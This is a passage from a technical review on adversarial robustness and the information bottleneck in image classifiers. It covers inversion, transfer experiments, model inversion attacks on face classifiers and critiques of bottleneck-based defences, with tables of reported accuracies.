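Terzi and colleagues also sped up inversion by adding noise to the network's weights, rather than by switching from a normal to a robust network. They added the noise once, before searching for an image whose representation in the noisy network matched the clean representation. The search took about 200 iterations, compared with about 8,000 without the noise, and gave better pictures. They suggest that the noise helps the search escape poor solutions early on.

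Both cases used the same target representation, containing the same information, and differed only in the search. An inversion can therefore be easier because the optimisation problem is better behaved, and the number of iterations does not measure how many bits a network keeps.

### What a new task can use

Transfer experiments test whether a representation keeps detail that the original labels didn't require. Terzi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on one data set, then kept nearly all the weights fixed and trained a new linear classifier on another. They retrained the normalisation layer just before the classifier so that differences in overall activation size shouldn't affect the result. For adversarial training, they limited the ℓ2 size of the perturbations to 1 for the CIFAR networks and 3 for the ImageNet networks.

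| Original data | New task | Adversarial training | Normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 58.3% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 88.1% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 70.6% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 84.7% |
| ImageNet | House numbers (SVHN) | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | Bird species | 35.9% | 53.6% |
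| ImageNet | Dog breeds | 66.3% | 88.4% |

Knowing whether an image looks more like a truck or a frog doesn't help identify a house number, so the CIFAR-10 networks would have been almost useless for SVHN if they had kept only information about their original labels. Both networks did better than guessing, so both kept detail irrelevant to those labels, and a linear classifier could use more of it in the robust network.

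The robust networks did worse on dogs and birds, where the new labels depend on fine distinctions that ImageNet's own labels also require. This is close to the opposite of what the information bottleneck recommends. The robust network has more usable detail about things its labels ignore and less about some things they depend on. (The dog pictures come from ImageNet itself, so the networks may have met some of the test images during training.)

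Terzi and colleagues found that the robust network's advantage tended to grow with the distance between the two data sets. The result for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 fits this pattern less well, because both contain cats, dogs and trucks. But CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so they may suit a network that relies less on fine texture.

The robust network's advantage nearly disappeared when more of the network was retrained. For networks first trained on CIFAR-100, retraining all the normalisation layers raised accuracy on SVHN to 91.3% for the robust network and 91.1% for the normal one. Retraining every weight raised both to 96.6%. These results don't show whether the normal network's original representation held the missing detail, because retraining earlier layers can let the network extract it from the images again.

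### A probe of single layers

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi measured how much of a layer's input a decoder can recover from that layer's output, using nine networks trained on ImageNet. They tested patches instead of whole images because a convolutional filter reads one small patch at a time. One type of ResNet-50 layer, for example, turns a patch of 1,152 values into 128 values.

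They took one patch from each of 40,000 images, trained a linear decoder to rebuild the patches, and tested it on patches from 8,000 other images. The score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}$$

Xu and colleagues had shown that this kind of score is a form of usable information, with linear decoders as the permitted set.

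In seven of the nine networks, among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the first scored close to 1.0 and the last only 0.1 to 0.4. The score depended more consistently on how many independent directions the input varied in, relative to the number of output channels, than on depth. Four ResNet-50 layers of identical size scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The input to the layer that scored 0.85 had only about half as many important directions as the inputs to the others.

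Spiridonov and colleagues repeated the test with random weights in the probed layer, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the layer's shape, and added four networks trained on CIFAR data. In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained weights scored lower on average than random ones, but the differences were small, ranging from −0.103 to +0.039. They also copied single properties of the trained weights into random ones. Copying the directions the weights respond to usually raised the score, while copying the relative strengths of those responses lowered it in every network.

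None of the 13 networks had adversarial training. Comparing a normal and a robust network of the same design, each with its own random-weight control, would show in which layers the difference in reconstruction arises.

A layer can score higher while holding fewer bits, because squared error gives most weight to directions with high variance. Suppose a patch varies in ten independent directions, one with a variance of 91 and nine with a variance of 1. A layer that keeps only the large direction, at high precision, scores about 0.91. A layer that keeps only the nine small directions, at the same relative precision, scores about 0.09 but holds nine times as many bits. Spiridonov and colleagues found such reversals in Gaussian models of ResNet-18 layers. In two layers, the trained filters carried fewer bits than random ones but scored higher when there was little noise.

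The peak signal-to-noise ratio depends on squared error, so robust networks could allow more accurate reconstructions of broad shapes and brightness while keeping fewer bits of fine detail.

### Reconstructing training data

In a model inversion attack, the attacker has the classifier and the name of a class, but no representation of an individual image. The attacker tries to produce an image that resembles the training data for that class. Such attacks test what can be learned about a class from the weights, not what information a layer keeps about an individual image.

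In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) attacked a normal and a robust WideResNet, both trained on CIFAR-10. They started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to raise the score for a chosen class. The normal network classified the image as a bird after 3 iterations and the robust one after 1,136, but only the attack on the robust network produced a clear, recognisable bird. This is another reason not to treat the speed of the search as a measure of information.

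On average, the reconstructions from the robust network were also closer to the nearest training image, at a pixel distance of 82.4 compared with 97.1 for the normal network. But the robust network had trained for twice as many epochs and labelled 99.7% of its training images correctly, compared with 95.7% for the normal one, so some of the extra leakage could come from its closer fit to the training images. Mejia and colleagues also judged the pictures largely by eye.

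Later studies of other attacks have broadly similar findings. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model without exchanging their data, *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) reports accurate reconstructions of training images from batches of up to 256. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) suggests that adversarial training may leak more information as the perturbation limit grows.

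The most detailed comparison comes from Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, who attacked classifiers trained to recognise people's faces. Their attack used a network that generates realistic faces, and a separate classifier judged whether each reconstruction showed the right person. They judged the same pictures twice, once with a normally trained classifier and once with an adversarially trained one. These are the shares judged correct for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs:

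| Network under attack | Normal judge | Adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training, smaller limit | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, larger limit | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training appears to protect privacy when a normally trained classifier scores the reconstructions, but to harm it when the scoring classifier is adversarially trained. Each classifier probably gives higher scores to reconstructions from networks that rely on features like its own, and Smith and colleagues treat neither set of scores as the truth. A third measure, the distance to real photographs in a face-recognition network's representation, doesn't settle the question. Under the strongest attacks, the normal network's reconstructions were closest to the real faces on FaceScrub, but on CelebA the closest came from the network trained with the smaller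 perturbation limit. Asking people to identify the faces would be a better test.

The results also depend on the attack. Changing its loss function and making its steps ten times larger raised the normal judge's figure from 82.3% to 96.9% for the normal network, and from 43.0% to 63.2% for the network with the larger limit.

### Dependence on the input and the type of feature

Privacy defences often aim to make a network's layers depend less on its inputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) measures this dependence with a kernel-based score called HSIC. A normal ResNet-152 scored about 72 in all four measured layers, and an attack recovered the right face 88.2% of the time. One defence cut the attack's success rate to 19.0% with almost no change in the HSIC scores. Another network scored below 10 in its first three measured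 layers, but the attack succeeded 81.5% of the time.

These results show that HSIC is a poor guide to leakage, but they are weaker evidence about information itself. The scores were so similar across most networks and layers that the measure may have been near its ceiling. The network with low early scores still scored 72 in its last measured layer, so it hadn't reduced the dependence everywhere.

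Torp and colleagues also trained a network on faces with randomly shuffled names. It memorised 99.6% of the training labels, but the attack produced poor reconstructions. With shuffled names, a class has no typical face for the attack to find, so the poor reconstructions don't show that the network stored nothing about the photographs.

Their strongest evidence comes from reversing adversarial training. They perturbed each image towards a different class and trained the network to predict that class, alongside ordinary training on clean images. This rewards the network for relying on non-robust features. They gave the extra training to five of ten networks, chosen at random, and it lowered the attack's success rate from 84% to 6.5%. Smith and colleagues later tried their stronger attacks on a network trained this way and recovered only 5.8% of the FaceScrub identities, as judged by the normal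 classifier.

The experiment shows that pushing a network towards non-robust features can make its training data much harder to reconstruct. It doesn't show that adversarial training makes reconstruction easier than normal training does, and the two judges disagree on that comparison.

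## Whether removing information makes a classifier robust

Torp and colleagues tested their idea by changing how networks were trained, and the bottleneck hypothesis can be tested the same way. If keeping less information about the input makes a classifier robust, a training method that forces it to do so should produce a robust classifier, even without adversarial examples. Several groups have built such methods. Others have added an information term to adversarial training, which is a weaker test because adversarial training already provides robustness and the term can only account for any change from that level.

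### The variational information bottleneck

Mutual information is too hard to compute at every training step. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* therefore replaces both parts of the bottleneck objective with bounds that a network can optimise. The network turns each image x into a Gaussian distribution p(t|x) and draws the representation t from it at random. A simple classifier q(y|t) then predicts the label. Training minimises

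$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p(t\mid x_i)}\left[-\log q(y_i\mid t)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(t\mid x_i)\,\Vert\,r(t)\right)\Big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, so lowering it raises the cross-entropy bound on label information. In the second term, r(t) is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average divergence of each image's distribution from r(t) is an upper bound on input information. If every image had the distribution r(t), the divergence would be zero and nobody could tell the images apart.

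For a single unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. A unit with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a divergence of 5.5 bits. Raising the standard deviation to 1 reduces the divergence to 2.9 bits, and also moving the mean to 0 reduces it to zero but makes the unit useless. A larger β therefore pushes the network towards noisier representations that lie closer together.

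On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues got a test error of 1.13% with a 256-unit representation, compared with 1.38% for normal training. Above a β of about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the representation no longer held the 3.32 bits needed to separate ten digits. They then attacked the networks on 1,000 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced normally trained networks' accuracy to 0%, while the bottleneck networks did significantly better over a broad range of β. Under a one-step attack, normally trained networks kept only 1% to 5% accuracy, and the bottleneck networks' advantage grew with β.

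Some of this robustness can't have come from compression, because a surprising amount remained under the Carlini–Wagner attack as β approached zero, where the objective no longer penalises information about the input. Alemi and colleagues attribute this remaining robustness to their classifier being approximately quadratic, which gives it more capacity for robustness than a linear one.

The bottleneck also gave limited protection on ImageNet. The attacker tried to make the network label 30 correctly classified images as "soccer ball" and failed on 13, but all 30 ended up with a wrong label, so accuracy under attack was zero. The bottleneck did force the attacker to make larger changes to the images, some of them visible.

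### The same networks under stronger attacks

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, repeated the MNIST experiment and again found large gains under the one-step attack. But at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey, some bottleneck networks still beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The attack had evidently failed to find adversarial examples that had to exist.

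This problem is usually called gradient obfuscation. Gradient attacks work only if the slope of the loss at the current image leads towards a wrong answer. If the loss is almost flat around the image, or very uneven, the attack fails to find adversarial examples that may be close by.

Restarting the attack from new random points helps expose the problem. Suppose a single run of PGD has a 10% chance of fooling a network on any given image. One run per image would give an estimate of 90% robust accuracy, but 50 independent runs per image would leave only 0.5% of the images correctly classified. Korshunova and colleagues attacked the MNIST networks with 40-step PGD at a limit of 0.2, and reduced accuracy to zero by adding restarts.

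Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the conditional entropy bottleneck, which is a closer test of whether removing information makes a classifier robust because it keeps information about the label. An earlier study had reported that networks trained this way could beat adversarially trained ones under PGD without losing accuracy on clean images. But in the new experiments, even some ordinary networks with no defence beat the 45.8% accuracy under PGD that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training, when PGD was run with one restart.

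Korshunova and colleagues then combined several stronger attacks, with up to 200 steps and ten restarts. The undefended networks' accuracy fell to 0%. The bottleneck networks' accuracy varied widely with their random starting weights, and the best network kept 15.8%. The loss around one of that network's test images was very flat, so the attacks may still have missed some adversarial examples. Korshunova and colleagues could not explain the variation between runs, and they called their results inconclusive on whether a bottleneck gives any real gain over an undefended network.

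### A robust bit and a fragile bit

A small artificial problem from the same study helps explain why the bottleneck might fail. Each input has two values. The first lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign gives the right label 90% of the time.

The best bottleneck solution keeps one bit, the sign of the first value. An attacker who can change each value by 1 can flip that sign for only a tenth of inputs, so this solution would keep 90% accuracy. But the bottleneck network that Korshunova and colleagues trained didn't rely on the first value alone, and it was vulnerable to an attack that shifted the second value by 1. They suggest several possible reasons, including approximations in the objective and the way training searches for a solution.

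Better optimisation would not solve the problem in general. Suppose the ranges are swapped, so that the perfectly reliable value lies between −1 and 1 and the less reliable one between −10 and 10. The best bottleneck solution still keeps the sign of the reliable value, with the same one bit of information about the input and one bit about the label. But the attacker can now flip that sign for every input, so accuracy under attack is 0%. The bottleneck objective scores both solutions the same because mutual information doesn't depend on the distance between inputs.

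Defences based on the information bottleneck can also account for the distance between inputs. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes a variant of the bottleneck with a separate penalty on Fisher information, which makes the representation less sensitive to small input changes. Zhu and colleagues' representation vulnerability also takes distance into account. Robustness obtained with either quantity would not show that low input information caused it.

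### The HSIC bottleneck

Another way around the cost of computing mutual information is to replace it with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), the kernel-based score that Torp and colleagues used to measure dependence on the input. HSIC compares similarities between pairs of images. If images that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in another, the score is high. For variables A and B, with (a, b) and (a′, b′) drawn independently,

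$$\mathrm{HSIC}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')\,k(b,b')] + \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]\,\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\big[\mathbb{E}_{a'}[k(a,a')]\,\mathbb{E}_{b'}[k(b,b')]\big]$$

where k is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two values are. On a batch of n images, one fills two n-by-n matrices, K and L, with the similarities for each variable, and estimates HSIC as tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)². The matrix H subtracts the averages.

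The four images of cats and dogs show how HSIC differs from mutual information. Take the simplest kernel, which scores 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise:

| What the representation does | HSIC with the image | HSIC with the label | Label information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells all four images apart | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1 bit |
| Merges the images of each class | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| Merges each cat with one of the dogs | 0.13 | 0 | 0 bits |
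| Merges all four images | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Merging each class doubles the HSIC with the label, although label information stays at 1 bit. Training a network to maximise HSIC therefore encourages tight class clusters, which maximising label information alone wouldn't do. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, HSIC also depends on the scale of the activations.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, added HSIC terms for every layer Tⱼ to the usual loss L:

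$$L + \lambda_x\sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(X,T_j) - \lambda_y\sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(Y,T_j)$$

They also proved that HSIC with the image limits how far a perturbation moves the output. For a network with a single output h, and perturbations δ that change each input value by at most r,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|h(X+\delta)-h(X)|\,\right] \le C\,r\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,T) + o(r)$$

The last term becomes negligible compared with r as r shrinks. The factor C grows as the number of input values increases and as r shrinks. The proof assumes continuous, bounded functions, sufficiently flexible kernels, and inputs whose values are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Pixels in photographs are not independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

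Even where the theorem holds, it limits how far the output moves on average, while robustness depends on whether the output crosses the boundary between classes. For example, dividing a network's output by ten makes it ten times less sensitive but changes none of the labels it predicts, on clean or attacked images. Wang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Their other theorem shows that lowering HSIC with the image also limits how much the output can vary across images, so they reward HSIC with the label at the same time.

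They report better robustness both with and without adversarial training. An independent comparison, in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, suggests that the gain with adversarial training is modest. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the HSIC bottleneck kept 49.75% accuracy, the same as TRADES, while standard adversarial training kept 47.76%. The comparison doesn't specify which of these methods the HSIC terms were added to, so the gain could be about two points over standard adversarial training or zero over TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the HSIC bottleneck was slightly below standard adversarial training, at 25.25% compared with 25.48%.

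### Penalising input information by itself

The most direct evidence about cause comes from switching the two HSIC terms on and off. Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, did this without adversarial training, using an objective of the same form. They also tried a filter that removes the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer with the lowest HSIC with the label. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, with ten-step PGD as the attack:

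| Terms added to the usual loss | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, PGD | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.99% | 0.10% | 92.19% | 0.00% |
| Penalty on input dependence | 41.69% | 0.16% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Reward for label dependence | 91.50% | 0.06% | 92.75% | 0.00% |
| Both | 92.03% | 12.39% | 93.32% | 3.85% |
| Both, plus the channel filter | 91.50% | 35.86% | 93.13% | 5.37% |

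On its own, penalising dependence on the input did not improve robustness and sharply reduced accuracy on clean images. The ResNet-18 scored exactly 10% on both clean and attacked images, the score a network gets by giving every image the same label. Only the combination of both terms helped. It favours representations in which each class forms a tight cluster far from the others, and plots of the networks' features show this kind of clustering. The results therefore fit a geometric explanation at least as well as one based on discarded information.

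The 35.86% accuracy also overstates the method's robustness. Xu, Perin and Picek applied the HSIC terms only to the last convolutional block and two fully connected layers, chosen because they did best under PGD. Applying the terms to all layers gave 25.61%. They then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. It used PGD to increase the whole training objective, including the HSIC terms, and cut accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38% in ten steps.

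With 100 steps, the adaptive attack left the network with 22.64% accuracy, so it was weaker than with 10 steps. More steps should not weaken a well-functioning attack, so this result suggests that the network's gradients were misleading. The 15.38% figure is better read as an upper limit on robust accuracy at this perturbation size, because a better attack could lower it further, although Xu, Perin and Picek concluded that the defence withstood the adaptive attack.

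### Two activation scores

Sperl and Böttinger worked in the opposite direction. In *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*, they looked for a quantity that changes during adversarial training and then trained networks to reproduce the change without adversarial examples. For a layer with outputs hⱼ, they computed

$$E(h) = -\sum_j h_j\log h_j$$

Their score E_N divides this sum by the number of units in each layer and averages the result over layers. Their score E_T is the average drop in E from each layer to the next. With M layers, everything between the first layer and the last cancels:

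$$E_T = \frac{E(h_1)-E(h_M)}{M-1}$$

Sperl and Böttinger trained a LeNet-5 adversarially on MNIST for 200 epochs and computed the scores E_N and E_T every five epochs. E_N had already fallen after five epochs, while E_T rose as the network became more robust. They interpreted the drop in E_N as consistent with Terzi and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training reduces information.

E_N isn't an entropy, although its formula looks like Shannon's. Shannon's formula takes probabilities, which add up to 1 and describe how often each outcome occurs, while E_N takes activations, which don't have to add up to 1, can be larger than 1, and describe the response to one image. Two activations of 0.5 give a score of 0.69. Doubling both gives a score of 0, and doubling them again gives −2.77, although a later layer could undo either change exactly. Each unit contributes most when its activation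 is about 0.37, so E_N can fall because activations grow or because they shrink. The score doesn't measure how well the layer distinguishes one image from another.

E_T has another problem. The first layer of a convolutional network has thousands of outputs, and the last has ten. If the last layer's outputs are probabilities, its score can't exceed 2.3, so E_T mostly reflects the size of the first layer's activations.

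To reproduce the rise in E_T, Sperl and Böttinger took normally trained networks and continued training on clean images with the loss

$$L + \lambda\left(\hat E_T - \sigma E_T\right)^2$$

Here E_T is the score of the original network, Ê_T is the current score and σ sets the target. They aimed for a rise of 65% on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10. They called the method entropic retraining, and it greatly reduced the success rates of most attacks:

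| Attack | LeNet-5, MNIST | Larger network, MNIST | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.9% → 14.5% | 99.8% → 1.1% | 100% → 83.2% |
| BIM, similar to PGD | 99.95% → 3.5% | 99.7% → 0.1% | 100% → 80.1% |
| One step | 79.6% → 3.0% | 59.9% → 0.1% | 96.2% → 75.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.0% → 5.2% | 99.6% → 0.7% | 100% → 69.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.2% → 0.6% | 4.8% → 0.0% | 98.4% → 67.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, counting all-black images | 90.8% → 90.6% | 89.0% → 91.2% | 100% → 94.9% |

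Accuracy on clean images changed little. It fell from 99.05% to 97.73% for LeNet-5, and rose from 83.10% to 85.60% on CIFAR-10.

Something was wrong with the Carlini–Wagner attack in Sperl and Böttinger's MNIST tests. Before retraining, it succeeded on fewer than 5% of images against networks with no defence, whereas Alemi and colleagues found that the same kind of attack left such networks with 0% accuracy. Most of Sperl and Böttinger's apparent successes were all-black images, which they reasonably discarded because nobody could recognise the digit. Since the attack mostly returned black images, we can't use these results to judge whether retraining helped.

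The PGD results on MNIST are suspiciously good. The larger network resisted almost 99% of PGD attacks at a limit of 0.3. With standard adversarial training at the same limit, Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information*, got 95.5% under 40-step PGD. The networks differ, but it would be surprising if training on clean images alone gave more robustness than training against the attack itself. Gradient obfuscation is a likelier explanation. Sperl and Böttinger report no test with repeated restarts, and they left adaptive attacks for future work.

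The experiment also had no control for the extra training. The CIFAR-10 network trained for another 500 epochs, with a different optimiser and learning rate, towards a target only 1% above its original score. Its clean accuracy rose by 2.5 points, so the extra training evidently changed more than E_T. Retraining a copy for the same time without the extra term would show how much of the effect came from the score.

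### Information terms on top of adversarial training

With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Xu, Perin and Picek added their HSIC information terms and channel filter to three kinds of adversarial training and tested each against five attacks. The average gain over adversarial training alone was 3.07 percentage points. For ResNet-18, the gain averaged only about 0.2 points over standard adversarial training or TRADES, and 3.5 points over the third method, MART.

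Xu, Perin and Picek's baselines left room for improvement. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 45.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while another group, whose method is described next, got 51.5% under 20 steps with the same kind of network. Xu, Perin and Picek say their method helps networks converge, so some of the gain may come from helping a poorly tuned network do so. In the adversarially trained VGG-16, the gain was still 2.6 points under 100-step PGD. The adaptive attack was less effective than ordinary PGD against that network, so it added little to the test, and they did not run the full AutoAttack.

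Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *InfoAT*, started from the idea that images with high input information are the easiest to attack, so they gave these images more weight during adversarial training. Mutual information is hard to estimate for a single image, so they instead used the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities p(x), which they argued is a lower bound on the mutual information.

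That argument confuses two entropies. If Ŷ is a label drawn from the predicted probabilities, its mutual information with the image is

$$I(X;\hat Y) = H(\hat Y) - \mathbb{E}_x\left[H(p(x))\right]$$

The entropy of individual predictions is subtracted when calculating how much information a network's predictions carry. A network that gives every image a probability of 10% for each of ten classes has the highest possible entropy on every image, 3.32 bits, but its predictions carry no information. If a network is always certain and uses all ten classes equally, its predictions have zero entropy and carry 3.32 bits of information. Images with high-entropy predictions are easy to attack, as expected, because the network is unsure about them.

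The full objective isn't a bottleneck either. Writing x′ for the attacked image, it is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y) + \lambda\,H(p(x))\,\lVert p(x')-p(x)\rVert^2 - \beta\,H(p(x'))$$

where CE is the classification loss. The middle term penalises changes in the prediction, most heavily for uncertain images. The last term rewards uncertainty on attacked images, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues interpret as keeping more information about them. When they replaced the entropy weight with an estimate of mutual information from MINE, the best accuracy under PGD was 57.76%, compared with 57.95% for the entropy version.

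For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, InfoAT beat standard adversarial training by 6.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 2.4 points under AutoAttack. Its lead over TRADES shrank from 4.0 points to 0.1. InfoAT kept 57.1% accuracy under an adaptive attack that Xu, Zhang and colleagues based on their own objective, but only 49.7% under AutoAttack. Attacks that don't use gradients did no better than AutoAttack, which makes serious gradient obfuscation unlikely here.

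Information bottleneck distillation is even further from measuring information. It trains a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, and its objective includes a squared difference between the student's features and the teacher's. This difference stands in for the compression term, but minimizing it doesn't force the student to keep less information about the image. If the teacher's features are detailed, matching them could make the student keep more.

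In the July 2026 study, Takahashi and colleagues added a second, normally trained teacher to improve accuracy on clean images. In their joint version, the student learns from the labels and features of both teachers. They compared it with earlier methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | What it adds to adversarial training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Nothing | 83.40% | 47.76% |
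| TRADES | A penalty on shifts in the output | 83.51% | 49.75% |
| HSIC bottleneck | HSIC terms for each layer | 85.07% | 49.75% |
| InfoAT | More weight on uncertain images | 83.99% | 49.78% |
| RSLAD | A robust teacher's predictions | 83.40% | 51.49% |
| Information bottleneck distillation | A robust teacher's predictions and features | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| Joint distillation | The same, plus a normal teacher | 84.02% | 51.89% |

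Most of the improvement from distillation also appears with RSLAD, which has no bottleneck term. That term, which supposedly represents compression, is associated with a further gain of 0.3 to 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, joint distillation was slightly less robust than the one-teacher version (28.79% versus 29.04%). Takahashi and colleagues didn't measure input information in any of the students, and they used standard attacks rather than one designed for their method.

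Yu and colleagues made the most selective use of the bottleneck. They penalise only information that the representation of an image doesn't share with that of its attacked version, and reward information that the two share. They bound the unwanted information by the divergence between the two representations' distributions, so in practice the penalty keeps a representation from changing under attack. This resembles applying the TRADES penalty to a hidden layer. Fur texture that no allowed perturbation can change would not be penalised, even if it were irrelevant to the label.

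For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report 57.40% accuracy under AutoAttack but 54.30% under 40-step PGD. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should be the stronger attack, as it was for every other method in their comparison. Their network also draws random noise in one layer, which can make attacks less effective. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about 54%, and its lead of almost seven points over the next-best method under AutoAttack is not reliable.

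### Compressed networks with a few sensitive directions

Some forms of compression make networks easier to attack. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose weights are easy to compress, either because a few units dominate each layer or because each weight matrix is close to low rank. The output of a low-rank matrix depends on only a few directions of its input. The study did not measure mutual information.

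Their main result concerns the largest singular value, or maximum stretch, of a weight matrix W. If W has h rows, and k of its singular values account for all but a share ε of their total, then

$$\lVert W\rVert_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-b}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\lVert W\rVert_F$$

where ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and b measures how unequal the k dominant values are. For weights of a given overall size, the limit rises as k gets smaller. An upper limit doesn't prove that the stretching itself increases, so the experiments matter.

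In the simplest experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They penalised the sum of the weight matrix's singular values to push it towards low rank, and reset its overall size at every step. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also lined up more closely with the dominant directions and shifted the representation further relative to its size.

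The same pattern appeared with larger convolutional networks and vision transformers. Adversarial training made networks more robust overall, but those with more compressible weights still lost some of that robustness. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images. Increasing only the size of the weights made networks easier to attack, but not more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

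A linear layer with noise shows how low information and high sensitivity can go together. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian values with variance 1, the layer adds noise with variance 1, and its squared singular values add up to 100:

| Singular values | Input information | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 values of 1 | 50 bits | 1 |
| 4 values of 5 | 9.4 bits | 5 |

Concentrating the layer's response in four directions removes more than 40 bits, but the worst perturbation moves the representation five times as far as before. This is a clear example of the largest-eigenvalue problem from the Fisher analysis, since information falls while the largest eigenvalue rises from 1 to 25.

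The result depends on holding the overall size of the weights fixed. Many penalties that make weights compressible also shrink them, which lowers sensitivity. Barsbey and colleagues found that, with one common penalty, the harm from compressibility eventually outweighed this benefit and robustness fell. Keeping the dominant filters closer to equal in size reduced the damage. Compression therefore need not make a network fragile, but a defence has to control how strongly the network responds along the directions it keeps.

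### Causal claims that survive

Reducing the information a classifier keeps about its input is not enough to make it robust. Even if a network keeps only one bit, that bit can be fragile, and Xu, Perin and Picek found that penalising dependence on the input by itself did not produce robustness. A bottleneck combined with a strong incentive to separate the classes may still give some robustness without adversarial training, but the best support for this is one set of CIFAR-10 networks whose results vary widely from run to run.

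There is better evidence that extra loss terms can improve adversarial training by a few points. Some of these terms penalise dependence on the input, one rewards uncertainty about attacked images, and others train the classifier to copy a teacher's features. Since such different terms give similar gains, lower input information is unlikely to be the common cause, and none of these studies checked whether it accounted for the gain.

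A robust classifier may still need low input information, even though low input information isn't enough to make it robust. Testing this would require training a network adversarially while rewarding it for keeping more information about the image, with noise built into the network to keep that information finite. If the network stayed robust to strong attacks as its input information rose, compression would be at most a side effect of adversarial training.
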